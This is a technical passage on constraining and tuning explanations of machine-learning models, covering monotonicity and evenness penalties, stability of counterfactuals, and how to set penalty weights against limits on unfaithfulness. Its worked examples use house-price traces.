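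Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance most on smaller datasets with many constrained features. This is plausible, but five datasets are too few to establish it. Performance fell only slightly on German Credit, by far the smallest dataset, although its 300 test cases leave a lot of uncertainty. It barely fell on Give Me Some Credit, where 60% of the features are constrained. The loss probably also depends on how often the true relation violates the constraint, which neither dataset size nor the number of constrained features measures.

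Generalised additive models can have the same constraint on each of their curves. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, tested this on about 81,000 trips in London, predicting whether people would walk, cycle, drive or take public transport. They required that a longer or more expensive trip never make an option more attractive. The prediction loss rose from 0.6744 to 0.6792, or about 0.7%. When they also constrained how the curves bend, the loss fell to 0.6757. These losses seem to be for trips outside the training data, where an extra constraint can lower the loss by reducing overfitting.

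Making every curve slope in one direction doesn't guarantee that the predicted probabilities will move in one direction. In a model that predicts a choice among several options, each option has a score, and its probability depends on all the scores. Suppose a longer drive lowers the score for driving by 1 but lowers the scores for the other options by 2. Driving then becomes more likely, even though every curve slopes downwards. Salvadé and Hillel prevent this by letting the travel time for each option affect only that option's score.

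### Counting the effects that change direction

A designer can also count non-monotone effects and trade them off against other goals. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, search for models that do well on four criteria: predictive performance, the number of features, the number of interactions, and the share of features with a non-monotone effect. The search produces a Pareto front, a set of models in which none can be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another.

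A feature is monotone only if its effect has the same direction whatever the values of the other features. If an extra bathroom raises the price of a large house but lowers the price of a small one, its effect is non-monotone. Because testing every combination of the other features is rarely possible, Schneider and colleagues treat a feature as non-monotone unless training enforced a direction, so their count of non-monotone features is an upper limit. They also require interacting features to share a constraint, although the definition of monotonicity doesn't. For example, in the product a·b, with a between −1 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, increasing a always increases the product, but increasing b decreases it when a is negative.

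One of their examples uses 72 weather measurements to predict days with high ozone. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, reached an AUC of 0.915 with all 72 measurements and no constraints. The most accurate model from the search reached 0.906 with 31 features, none of them constrained to one direction. The best model in which every effect was one-way reached 0.874 with 11 features.

Monotonicity alone does not explain the drop to 0.874. A linear model with 57 features reached 0.894, and linear effects are always one-way, so one-way effects need not lower the score on this dataset by more than 0.021 relative to XGBoost. The rest of the drop must come from something else, such as the small number of features or the limits of the search.

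In about 40% of runs across 20 datasets, the search found a model that was at least as good as a tuned XGBoost model on all four criteria and better on at least one. The comparison put XGBoost at a disadvantage because it counted every feature XGBoost used as non-monotone.

### Accuracy lost and faithfulness lost

All these results concern accuracy about actual outcomes. A constraint can improve that accuracy and still make an explanation unfaithful.

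In the example with five houses, suppose the true prices are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, while the model predicts 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4. Replacing the model with its best non-decreasing fit would reduce the prediction error from 0.6 to zero. But if the same fit were used to explain the original model, its unfaithfulness would be 0.6. A near-zero loss of accuracy, as on the Lending Club data, is therefore no evidence that a monotonic explanation of an existing model would be faithful.

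In the London study, for example, most travel-time curves looked much the same with and without the constraint, but the curve for cycling time changed because the unconstrained version broke the rule that a longer trip is less attractive. A transport planner using the unconstrained model would need to know about this reversal. Anyone who objects to a reversal should retrain the model with the constraint and explain the new model, because constraining only the explanation leaves the odd predictions in place and makes them harder to notice.

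### One-way steps in advice

Zhang and colleagues cite StEP, the method that gives refused applicants stepwise advice, among their sources for monotonicity. But its monotonicity condition is about the data rather than the path. For each cluster of cases, Hamer and colleagues calculate the advised direction from the applicant's current position x:

d = Σ α(‖x′ − x‖) · (x′ − x)

The sum runs over the approved cases x′ in the cluster, and α is a nonnegative weight that depends on the distance. The condition is that adding an approved case with more savings than the applicant can't reduce the advised change in savings. The formula satisfies this condition because the new case adds α times a positive difference to the sum.

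The path can still reverse direction. Suppose a cluster contains a single approved case, with savings of $10,000 and a credit score of 700. An applicant with $8,000 and a score of 600 saves another $4,000, but the model still refuses the loan because of the score. The applicant's $12,000 is now more than the approved case's savings, so the next advice is to raise the score and reduce the savings. The model's estimated chance of approval can also fall along the path, because the formula uses only the model's yes/no decisions on cases in the data.

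StEP lets a designer rule out impossible reversals by restricting a feature to one direction of change, so that the advice never tells people to become younger or less educated. A trace can reduce a house's age by 20 years because nobody has to carry out its steps.

Hamer and colleagues tested StEP on three datasets with three types of model, generating three paths for each person. At least one path led to a favourable decision for 89% to 100% of people, depending on the dataset and model. In the worst case, 47% of individual paths succeeded. On credit card data with a logistic regression model, the successful paths ended at an average distance of 7.1 from the starting point, compared with 35.3 for DiCE, an established method that proposes the whole change at once. Everyone in that test still had a successful path when each move included a random deviation half as large as the advised step.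 These are good results for a method of giving advice, but the tests didn't count reversals, so they provide little support for making a trace monotonic.

### The trace's penalty

For traces, the monotonicity penalty compares each change with the one just before it:

L_M = Σ_τ [ReLU(−Δχ_τ · Δχ_{τ−1}) + ReLU(−Δỹ_τ · Δỹ_{τ−1})]

Δχ_τ is the change in an attribute at step τ, and Δỹ_τ is the change in the trace's price. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Two changes in the same direction have a positive product, so they add nothing to the penalty. If living area changes by +2 and then by −1, the product is −2 and the penalty is 2.

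The penalty misses a reversal when the value stays the same for a step in between. If living area changes by +2, 0 and −1, both products of consecutive changes are zero, so the penalty is zero even though the house has grown and then shrunk. This is a serious gap because such steps are normal in a sparse trace. When each step changes a single attribute, living area has to stay the same while the condition changes. The attribute part of the penalty is therefore least effective in the traces that are easiest to read.

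A designer could measure the total backtracking instead:

B = Σ_τ |Δχ_τ| − |χ_T − χ₀|

For the changes +2, 0 and −1, this is 3 − 1 = 2. The L1 sparsity penalty already discourages backtracking in the attributes, so B is most useful when applied to the price, with ỹ replacing χ.

The penalty also depends on which changes are next to each other. In the trace from the $600,000 house, the price changes by −76.8, +2.8 and +44.8, in thousands of dollars. The price part of the penalty is 76.8 × 2.8, or about 215. If the distance changed before the condition and the amounts stayed the same, it would be 76.8 × 44.8, or about 3,441. The price reverses direction once in both orders, but the price part of the penalty is 16 times as large in the second.

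Its size depends on the units too. Measuring prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the price part by a million and the unfaithfulness by only a thousand. A value of λ_M that works for one dataset may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

### Why more weight may not mean fewer reversals

When Zhang and colleagues raised λ_M on the King County data, unfaithfulness rose. According to their paper's main text, the number of reversals did not change in practice, but according to the caption of the results figure, it fell. Both could be true if the fall was very small. The researchers chose λ_M = 1 to limit the loss of faithfulness, and they suggest that the attributes in the dataset may already have been quite monotonic.

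This guess may be right about the attributes, especially if the sparsity penalty was active at the time, but it fits the price less well. The paper's stepwise tables cover a house, a building's energy use, a cancer drug and a crop, and in each the predicted value reverses direction once. The crop yield, for instance, falls from 13,000 tonnes to 11,900 and then rises to 13,200. These tables only illustrate the interface, but a reversal is expected when some attributes raise the value and others lower it.

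A more likely explanation is that the penalty can fall without removing a reversal. If the adjustments have different signs and each step changes one attribute, at least one reversal is unavoidable, but training can still reduce the penalty by shrinking the adjustments on either side of it. For example, halving the +2.8 adjustment for the condition would halve the penalty of 215 and leave the reversal in place. The smaller adjustment might no longer match the model, so unfaithfulness would rise while the number of reversals stayed the same, which is the pattern the main text reports. Counting reversals in attributes and in prices separately would help test this, but the study reports a single count.

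Reordering the steps is an easier way to limit reversals in the price. With the order +2.8, −76.8, +44.8, the price changes direction twice. Putting all the increases before all the decreases, or the other way round, leaves only one reversal, however many steps there are. If the model has interactions, the amounts depend on the order, so the designer has to recalculate them from the model's predictions and check that their signs are still the same.

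## Evenness: spreading the change over steps of similar size

Reordering the steps of a trace can remove reversals, but it doesn't make the steps more similar in size. In the trace from the $600,000 house, the smaller living area lowers the price by $76,800, while the better condition raises it by only $2,800. Zhang and colleagues include a penalty that favours steps of similar size.

### The penalty

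A trace is even if its steps change the predicted value by similar amounts. If Δỹ_τ is the change in the trace's price at step τ, and μ is the average change per step, the penalty is

L_E = Σ_τ (Δỹ_τ − μ)²

The house's three steps change the price by −76.8, +2.8 and +44.8, in thousands of dollars, an average of about −9.7. The squared deviations from this average are 4,498, 157 and 2,974, for a total of about 7,629. The order of the steps does not affect this total, but it can greatly change the monotonicity penalty.

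The penalty compares signed changes, so steps of −45 and +45 count as very uneven even though they are the same size. With absolute values, the house's total would be about 2,755 instead of 7,629, so nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the steps having different directions.

Zhang and colleagues measure the result with the variance, which is the sum divided by the number of steps. For the house, the variance is 2,543. Variance can be misleading when traces have different numbers of steps. For example, adding a fourth step that changes nothing would raise the sum slightly, to 7,700, but lower the variance to 1,925.

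### Why a small weight does most of the work

On the King County data, raising the evenness weight λ_E reduced unevenness but increased unfaithfulness. Zhang and colleagues chose a weight of 1 because unevenness dropped markedly at that value, and higher weights reduced it little further while making the explanations less faithful.

A simplified version of the problem has the same pattern. Let e_τ be the change in the model's own prediction at step τ, and a_τ the amount that the explanation shows. Suppose a designer minimises

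Σ (a_τ − e_τ)² + λ Σ (a_τ − ā)²

where ā is the average of the amounts. Setting the derivative for each step to zero gives (a_τ − e_τ) + λ(a_τ − ā) = 0. Adding up these equations over all the steps makes the second part vanish, so ā must equal the average of the model's changes, ē. The solution is then

a_τ = ē + (e_τ − ē)/(1 + λ)

The penalty pulls every amount towards the average. The table shows the effect on the house's three steps, assuming that −76.8, +2.8 and +44.8 are the model's own changes.

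| λ | Living area | Condition | Distance | Unevenness | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −76.8 | +2.8 | +44.8 | 7,629 | 0 |
| 1 | −43.3 | −3.5 | +17.5 | 1,907 | 1,907 |
| 3 | −26.5 | −6.6 | +3.9 | 477 | 4,291 |
| 10 | −15.8 | −8.6 | −4.8 | 63 | 6,305 |

A weight of 1 removes three-quarters of the unevenness. Raising it from 1 to 10 removes most of the rest but more than triples the error.

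Even a weight of 1 can mislead a reader. The improved condition now seems to lower the price by $3,500, although it raises the model's prediction by $2,800. The three amounts still add up to about −29.2, so the final price is the same as before. A test of only the final estimate, like Zhang and colleagues', would not detect this error.

In their study, unfaithfulness at the final estimate rose, so training must have changed the totals as well. This could happen if the training loss sums the gaps at all the houses along the trace. In this example, the model's predictions after the three steps are $76,800, $74,000 and $29,200 below the starting value. Three equal decreases of about $9,700 match the final house and miss the other two by a total of $121,600. Three equal decreases of $37,000 match the second house and miss the other two by the same total, but $81,800 of that error is at the final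 house. Because the totals are equal, the loss does not favor the first trace.

Like the monotonicity penalty, the evenness penalty depends on the units of the price, so a weight of 1 may not suit other datasets.

### Stability is a different property

Zhang and colleagues say that evenness ensures stable explanations, and cite *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021). But that paper is about whether similar cases get similar explanations. In one of its examples, a lender refuses two applicants with similar finances. One learns that a slightly higher income would have been enough, and the other that they needed a much higher income and several other changes. Artelt and colleagues consider this unfair.

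They measure instability as the expected distance between two counterfactuals:

E[d(CF(x), CF(x′))]

CF(x) is the counterfactual for the original case, and x′ is a slightly altered copy of that case. The formula does not measure step size. Two almost identical houses could get the same uneven trace, which would be perfectly stable. They could also get traces with equal steps that change different attributes, which would be even but unstable.

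The paper shows how counterfactuals can be unstable when a model makes yes/no decisions using a linear formula and the counterfactual is the nearest case on the decision boundary. Random noise added to a case moves its counterfactual along the boundary, unless the noise points directly towards or away from the boundary. With d attributes and noise of variance 1 in each, the expected squared distance between the counterfactuals with and without noise is therefore d − 1, or 5 for the six house attributes, and making the steps more even would not change this.

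Sparsity can make explanations less stable. Artelt and colleagues point out that counterfactuals that minimise the L1 distance may change entirely different features for neighbouring cases. If living area and build grade have almost the same effect on a decision, a tiny difference between two houses can determine which of these features the explanation mentions. To improve stability, they suggest using plausible counterfactuals, which resemble common cases in the data. Their experiments provide some evidence that this works.

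In a perfectly even trace, every step equals the total change divided by the number of steps. The amounts are therefore stable in the sense that they hardly vary between similar houses unless the model's predictions do. But equal amounts don't show which attributes matter most. A better reason for evenness is that some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed distrusted very large adjustments, although they objected to size rather than to differences in size.

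### Even steps and concentrated attributions

Researchers who study feature attributions often want the opposite of evenness. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, treat an explanation as most complex when every feature gets an equal share of the attribution, and as simplest when one feature gets all of it. They first convert the attributions φ into shares and then calculate the entropy of the shares:

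pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the house's three adjustments, the shares are about 62%, 2% and 36%, and the entropy is 0.75. Three equal adjustments would have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three features. When each step changes one attribute and no attribute changes twice, the adjustments are also the attributions. In that case, making the steps more even usually makes the explanation more complex by this measure.

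The two measures aren't exact opposites, because entropy ignores signs. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which one method attributes (−1, 0) to two features and another attributes (0, 1). Each explanation has an entropy of zero, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy, ln 2. The evenness penalty is 0.5 for all three. Averaging explanations to reduce noise can therefore make the result more complex by the entropy measure without making it more even.

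Entropy is still used to measure complexity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it for attributions to words, on the grounds that even a short list of the most important features should have distinct rather than uniform scores. But Subhash and colleagues note that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match how people think of complexity. For example, an explanation that gives one feature 90% of the attribution and fifty others 0.2% each has an entropy of about 0.72. That is lower than the house's 0.75, although the reader has to read 51 numbers instead of three.

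Designers can also train the model itself to have concentrated attributions. In *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, Saadallah (2025) adds an entropy penalty and a separate stability penalty to the training loss of LightGBM, a library that builds models from decision trees. Averaged over five classification datasets, entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose slightly from 0.914 to 0.921. Over five regression datasets, entropy fell from 1.17 to 1.12. Stability did not improve, going from 0.865 to 0.860 for classification and from 0.64 to 0.63 for regression.

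So a method can make attributions more concentrated without making them more stable, even when it includes a penalty for instability. The penalty's form may be part of the problem. Saadallah describes it as comparing similar cases, but the formula averages over all pairs. The penalty would therefore push the attributions for a cottage and a mansion together just as strongly as those for two neighbouring cottages.

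The better preference depends on what the reader needs. A reader who wants to know which attributes matter most benefits from a concentrated list, if a few attributes really do account for most of the model's prediction. A reader following a price step by step may find smaller changes easier to check. The two preferences can coincide. If living area accounts for a whole difference of $90,000, a trace could change living area in three equal steps of $30,000, and the attribution would still belong to a single attribute. But this trace would change living area three times, which disjointness discourages.

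### Smoothness between related features

A smoothness penalty also pulls numbers together, but it takes into account which features are related. Tadesse and colleagues define it for one explanation as

Σ_{d,d′} (w_d − w_{d′})² S_{dd′}

where w_d is the weight of feature d, and S_{dd′} measures how similar features d and d′ are. In an image, for example, S can be large for neighbouring pixels and close to zero for distant ones.

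Suppose the model's rates of change for two related features are 5 and 2. A designer minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared difference between the two weights. At λ = 1, the best weights are 4 and 3. Their sum is still 7, but their difference has shrunk from 3 to 1. In general, the difference shrinks to 3/(1 + 2λ).

Evenness is a special case of smoothness in which all pairs of steps count as equally related. For T steps,

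Σ_{τ<σ} (Δỹ_τ − Δỹ_σ)² = T · L_E

For the house, the squared differences between pairs are 6,336, 14,787 and 1,764. They add up to 22,887, which is three times 7,629.

Evenness is harder to justify than smoothness. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a large difference between their scores may well be noise. We have no similar reason to expect a smaller living area and a better condition to have the same effect on a price. A designer could compare only steps that change the same attribute. That would discourage splitting the living-area change into steps of −70 and −6.8, without favouring similar effects for living area and condition.

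Smoothness also differs from stability. Tadesse and colleagues show this with SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over slightly altered copies of an input. In their image example, SmoothGrad could trade faithfulness for stability, but it did not make the scores within an explanation smoother. Using separate penalties for smoothness and stability let them control each one.

### Capping the largest step

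If the problem is that large adjustments look suspicious, a designer can limit their size directly:

|Δỹ_τ| ≤ K for every step τ

The variance penalty and the cap can give different results. Three steps of −$200,000 have zero variance but exceed a cap of $50,000, while steps of −$40,000 and −$2,000 fall within that cap but have some variance. The variance penalty also pushes small adjustments towards the average, which a cap does not do. The $2,800 for the condition is probably small because the condition matters little to the model in this comparison, and a faithful explanation should keep it small.

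With a cap of $50,000 per step, the change in the house's living area needs two steps, and the trace has four steps in total. With a cap of $25,000, living area needs four steps and distance needs two, so the trace has seven. Comparing caps shows how many steps a reader must accept to avoid large ones.

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, tested a related idea on features instead of steps. They trained neural networks with a penalty on the largest attribution, so that no single feature would become too important. This could be useful in security, where an attacker might tamper with one sensor. They measured how unequal the attributions were by dividing the standard deviation of their absolute values by the mean.

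| Dataset | Penalty | Inequality of attributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | None | 1.05 | 58.7% |
| Yeast | Largest attribution | 0.77 | 59.2% |
| Yeast | L1 | 1.23 | 59.2% |
| Breast cancer | None | 2.04 | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | Largest attribution | 1.28 | 95.7% |

The penalty on the largest attribution made the attributions more equal on both datasets, and the L1 penalty made them less equal on the yeast data. Accuracy hardly changed. But these penalties changed the models themselves, so the results don't show that an explanation of an existing model could be made more even without losing much faithfulness.

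Fannie Mae's guidelines for property appraisers used to cap net adjustments (the signed sum) at 15% of the Comparable's sale price and gross adjustments (the sum of absolute values) at 25%. The trace from the $600,000 house would have met both guidelines, with net adjustments of about 5% and gross adjustments of about 21%.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2014-16* (2014) dropped both guidelines after an analysis of appraisal data. Fannie Mae now expects adjustments that reflect the market "without regard to arbitrary limits on the size of the adjustment". If the adjustments are large enough to indicate that the house may not fit its neighbourhood, the lender's underwriter has to decide whether the evidence supports the valuation.

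The same approach would suit a trace. If the model's prediction changes by $76,800, shrinking the adjustment to meet a cap makes the explanation false. A designer could instead look for a Comparable closer to the Subject, or mark any adjustment above the cap so the reader knows to check it.

### Where the constraints conflict

The table shows five ways to go from the $600,000 house to the Subject, assuming that each attribute has a straight-line effect and that the attributes don't interact.

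| Route | Changes in price | L_E | Most attributes changed in one step | Most changes to one attribute | Price reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | −76.8, +2.8, +44.8 | 7,629 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Living area in two halves | −38.4, −38.4, +2.8, +44.8 | 4,751 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Living area and distance together | −32.0, +2.8 | 606 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A third of every change at each step | −9.7, −9.7, −9.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
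| Everything at once | −29.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting the living-area change reduces the unevenness by more than a third, but it breaks disjointness because living area changes twice. Combining attributes reduces the unevenness much further, but the reader can no longer see what each attribute contributes. If the last route had to have three steps, two of them empty, its penalty would be 568. Empty steps raise the penalty, but here it is still lower than the penalty for changing one attribute at a time.

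When a trace changes one attribute at a time, and some changes raise the price while others lower it, the price must reverse direction at least once, whatever the order of the changes. The steps also cannot be perfectly even, because equal steps would all move the price in the same direction.

A designer can calculate how uneven such a trace must remain. Let G be the gross total of the adjustments and D the net total. The squares of T numbers add up to at least the square of their total absolute size divided by T, so

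L_E = Σ_τ (Δỹ_τ)² − D²/T ≥ (G² − D²)/T

For the house, G is 124.4 and D is −29.2, so the minimum is about 14,623/T, which is 4,874 with three steps and 1,462 with ten. No trace that changes one attribute at a time can go below this minimum and still match the model at every step. If training produces a lower value, it has either combined attributes or changed the amounts.

Some changes, such as a one-point improvement in a house's condition, can't be split into smaller steps. In the salary data, five of the six attributes are categories, such as country and job title, and there is nothing halfway between two countries. For these attributes, the only ways to reduce unevenness are to combine changes or to misstate them.

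Combining changes is most misleading when they cancel out. Suppose the Subject is smaller than the Comparable, which lowers the price by $45,000, and closer to downtown, which raises it by $45,000. As separate steps, these changes have an unevenness of 4,050 and one reversal. Merged into one step, they change the price by zero, so the trace has zero unevenness and no reversals. The final price is still right, but a reader would conclude that neither difference matters to the model.

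In Zhang and colleagues' cancer drug example, changing the tissue type lowers the predicted drug concentration by 2.5 μM, and changing the screening medium raises it by 2.5 μM. Their interface shows the two changes in separate steps. If one step combined them, the effects would cancel out and neither would appear in the table.

A cap on whole steps has the same weakness, since changes of −$76,800 and +$44,800 combine into −$32,000, which is well below $50,000 in size. The cap should therefore apply to each attribute's adjustment within a step. A designer can also add the penalty on pairs of attributes that change in the same step, as described for sparsity, and make it strong enough to outweigh the gain from merging. Printing the total increase and the total decrease below the table would also help, because the net change can be much smaller than either. For the trace from the $600,000 house,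 the totals are $47,600 and $76,800, and the net change is about −$29,000.

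## Setting the weights so that unfaithfulness stays small

The penalties for sparsity, disjointness, monotonicity and evenness can all make a trace less faithful, by an amount that depends on their weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all five weights in the loss by the same positive number doesn't change which trace has the lowest loss. A designer can therefore fix one weight and choose the others relative to it.

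### Varying one weight at a time

Zhang and colleagues fixed the faithfulness weight at 1 and varied the other four on the King County data. They plotted unfaithfulness and a measure of simplicity (the number of adjustments, the number of reversals or the variance of the steps) against each weight. They set each weight at the point where simplicity began to improve more slowly or unfaithfulness began to rise faster. This gave weights of 10 for sparsity and disjointness and 1 for monotonicity and evenness.

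This sweep shows roughly how much each penalty increases unfaithfulness, but it covers only one of the five datasets. The team also chose the stopping points by eye, and where a curve seems to flatten can depend on the scale of the axis. A drop that looks sudden when the weight runs from 0 to 100 on a linear axis can look gradual on a logarithmic one.

Trying widely spaced values of the weight λ can also miss some explanations. In the earlier example with rates of change g = (5, 2, 0.5, −0.3), the L1 penalty removes every rate with magnitude up to λ/2. A sweep over λ = 0.1, 1 and 10 would give explanations with four features, two features and none. It would miss the three-feature explanation, which requires λ between 0.6 and 1, and the one-feature explanation, which requires λ between 4 and 10.

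Varying one weight at a time can also miss interactions. Sparsity and disjointness both reduce the number of adjustments, so once one of them has a weight of 10, the other may have little left to remove but still make the trace less faithful. Testing every combination of five values for each weight takes 625 settings, compared with 20 for separate sweeps. A quicker check is to start from the chosen combination, then halve, double and remove each weight in turn, which takes 12 more settings. If removing a penalty makes the trace much more faithful and hardly less readable, the designer should leave it out. Zhang and colleagues built traces without each penalty to show to real estate professionals, but they don't report how unfaithful those traces were.

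### Finding the knee automatically

The knee of a trade-off curve is the point where it turns from steep to flat. To find it without judging by eye, the designer can plot unfaithfulness against the measure of complexity, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve. The knee is the point farthest below the line.

An example is the simplified evenness problem from the previous section, with weights of 0, 1, 3 and 10 for the house's three steps. After rescaling, the point for λ = 1 has an error of 0.30 and an unevenness of 0.24, so it is 0.45 below the line. The point for λ = 3 is only 0.26 below it. The best weight under the rule is therefore 1, the same weight Zhang and colleagues chose by eye.

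That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In this problem, unevenness is proportional to r² and squared error to (1 − r)², where r = 1/(1 + λ). If the sweep runs to very large weights, the distance below the line is

1 − r² − (1 − r)² = 2r(1 − r)

This is largest at r = 1/2, or λ = 1, for every house. If the sweep stops at λ = 1, the same rule gives a knee at λ = 1/3. The knee's position therefore depends on the form of the penalty and the range of the sweep, not on how much error a reader can accept. At λ = 1, the price after the first step differs from the model's by $33,500.

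A knee is a reasonable place to start, but the designer still has to look at the size of the error there.

### Why a weight doesn't carry over to other data

Each weight is an exchange rate between a penalty and unfaithfulness. With a disjointness weight of 10, avoiding one repeated change justifies up to 10 more units of unfaithfulness. That is $10 if the prices are in dollars, so the penalty hardly matters, but $10,000 if they are in thousands of dollars.

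The penalties also respond differently to a change of units. The table shows the effect of multiplying every price by k, and how each weight would have to change to keep the same balance with a faithfulness weight of 1.

| Term | Effect on the term | Change needed in its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Multiplied by k | None |
| Sparsity | None | Multiply by k |
| Disjointness | None | Multiply by k |
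| Monotonicity of the attributes | None | Multiply by k |
| Monotonicity of the price | Multiplied by k² | Divide by k |
| Evenness | Multiplied by k² | Divide by k |

If the price were measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, keeping the same balance would mean changing a sparsity weight of 10 to 10,000 and an evenness weight of 1 to 0.001. The monotonicity penalty is a bigger problem because its two parts, one for the attributes and one for the price, share the weight λ_M but need opposite changes. They should therefore have separate weights.

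To remove the units, the designer standardises the data, dividing every price by the standard deviation of the model's predictions and every attribute by its own standard deviation. If the predictions have a standard deviation of $300,000, a gap of $20,000 becomes 0.067, and the house's unevenness of 7,629 becomes 7,629/300², or 0.085. With prices in thousands of dollars, the evenness term was about 380 times as large as the gap. After standardising, it is about 1.3 times as large, so a weight near 1 is at least a sensible starting point.

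The sparsity penalty also needs correcting because it is larger for houses that are further apart. Dividing it by the L1 distance between the Comparable and the Subject gives 1 for any trace without backtracking.

Even standardised weights don't transfer reliably between tasks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a weight's effect depends on the shape of the functions as well as their scale, so a value that works for one task may fail on another. For example, living area can change in small steps, but a developer's country can't. The same evenness weight might therefore split a change in the house data but distort one in the salary data.

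### Setting a limit on unfaithfulness

A designer can turn the problem round by choosing the largest acceptable unfaithfulness, ε, and looking for the simplest explanation within it:

choose g to minimise P(g), subject to U(g) ≤ ε

Unlike λ, the limit has a plain meaning. An outsider can check whether the explanations are within $10,000 of the model on average, but has no similar test for whether a weight of 10 was right. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar point about accountability, that relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

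The table applies this to the four rates of change. The threshold is half the L1 weight, and the last column gives the error after refitting the remaining weights without the penalty.

| Threshold | Features kept | Squared error | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 0.57 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.34 | 4.34 |

With a limit of 1 on the squared error, a threshold of 0.5 leaves two features and an error of 0.84. Raising the threshold further adds error without removing a feature until it reaches 2. An algorithm that minimised the L1 norm within the limit would still raise the threshold to about 0.57, because smaller weights reduce the norm even though they are no easier to read. The designer can avoid this by counting features directly and choosing the most faithful of the equally short explanations.

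The limit should also apply after refitting. Under a limit of 0.3, the shrunken explanations need all four features, because those with three have an error of at least 0.36. The refitted explanation with three features has an error of only 0.09.

For a trace, the limit should cover every price the reader sees. In the simplified evenness problem, the final price is correct at every weight, so a limit on the final price alone would not restrict the weight. A limit of $10,000 at every step allows a weight of at most about 0.175, which reduces the unevenness by 28%, compared with 75% at a weight of 1.

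### Finding the weight that meets the limit

With a single penalty, raising the weight never makes the best explanation more faithful. A designer can therefore find the largest acceptable weight by bisection, which means repeatedly trying the middle of the range and keeping the half that contains the limit. This takes several complete fits. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, half of a neural network's parameters had to equal zero, and bisection took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

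Their preferred alternative adjusts the weight during training. Applied to an explanation, it would use the quantity

P(g) + μ(U(g) − ε)

Here μ multiplies unfaithfulness rather than the penalty, so a large μ corresponds to a small λ. Training alternates between improving g and updating μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(U(g) − ε))

The step size η sets how fast μ changes. While the explanation's unfaithfulness is over the limit, μ rises and pushes training towards faithfulness. Once unfaithfulness is within the limit, μ falls and training can simplify the explanation further.

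In one test by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed on that target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. The adjusting method landed on the target with 15 of the same 20 values as step sizes. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable weight, but it would have taken more runs. Adjusting the weight added only about 5% to the time of each run.

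With this method, the weight μ can oscillate, or it can keep growing while the explanation is over the limit and then stay too high. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) adds a restart rule to deal with the second problem, and reports reliable control of sparsity in many kinds of neural network while keeping performance competitive. If μ never stops growing, the limit is probably impossible to meet.

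Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements that aren't negotiable, and accept penalties for preferences and for proxies without a clear threshold. For explanations, it makes sense to put a limit on unfaithfulness and keep penalties for readability, because a designer can often say how many dollars of error are too many, but nobody knows how much unevenness is too much.

The designer still has to weight the readability penalties against each other or rank them. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) takes objectives in order of priority. For a trace, the designer might first minimise the number of attributes changed per step, then repeated changes, and use reversals only to break ties. This order fits Zhang and colleagues' interviews, in which people valued sparsity and disjointness more than monotonicity.

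### How large the limit should be

The right limit depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. Suppose a decision depends on whether the model's prediction is above a cut-off c. The explanation implies the same decision as the model whenever

|g(x) − f(x)| < |f(x) − c|

In the earlier example of a bank with a cut-off of $500,000, the 106-year-old house qualifies by only $4,600, so an explanation that is $10,000 too low would imply a refusal. For the $900,000 house, the same error makes no difference. A designer could therefore limit the explanation's error strictly near the cut-off and more loosely elsewhere.

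A buyer who mainly wants to know the sale price can accept more unfaithfulness, because an extra $10,000 of error is small next to the model's own average error. An auditor looking for mistakes in the model needs a stricter limit. Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations, even complex ones. Robust explanations worked better for predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs, and smooth ones worked better for detecting bias.

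Designers then need to check the limit on new cases. Someone who tries many weights on the same houses and keeps the best will partly fit the weights to those houses. Comparable and Subject pairs not used to choose the weights give a fairer estimate. Ramirez and colleagues note that meeting a limit on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, though penalties have the same problem.

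The number of new pairs limits what such a check can establish. If the true share of traces over the limit is p, the chance of seeing none among n random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A designer who tests 300 new pairs and finds none over the limit can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. With only 30 pairs, the share could still be nearly 10%.

Some explanations can also be seriously wrong even when the average gap is small. Suppose 95 explanations are off by $2,000 and five are off by $100,000. The average gap is $6,900, which meets a limit of $10,000. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases with a gap of at least a can't exceed the average gap divided by a, because gaps can't be negative. An average of $10,000 therefore still allows up to one house in ten to be off by $100,000 or more.

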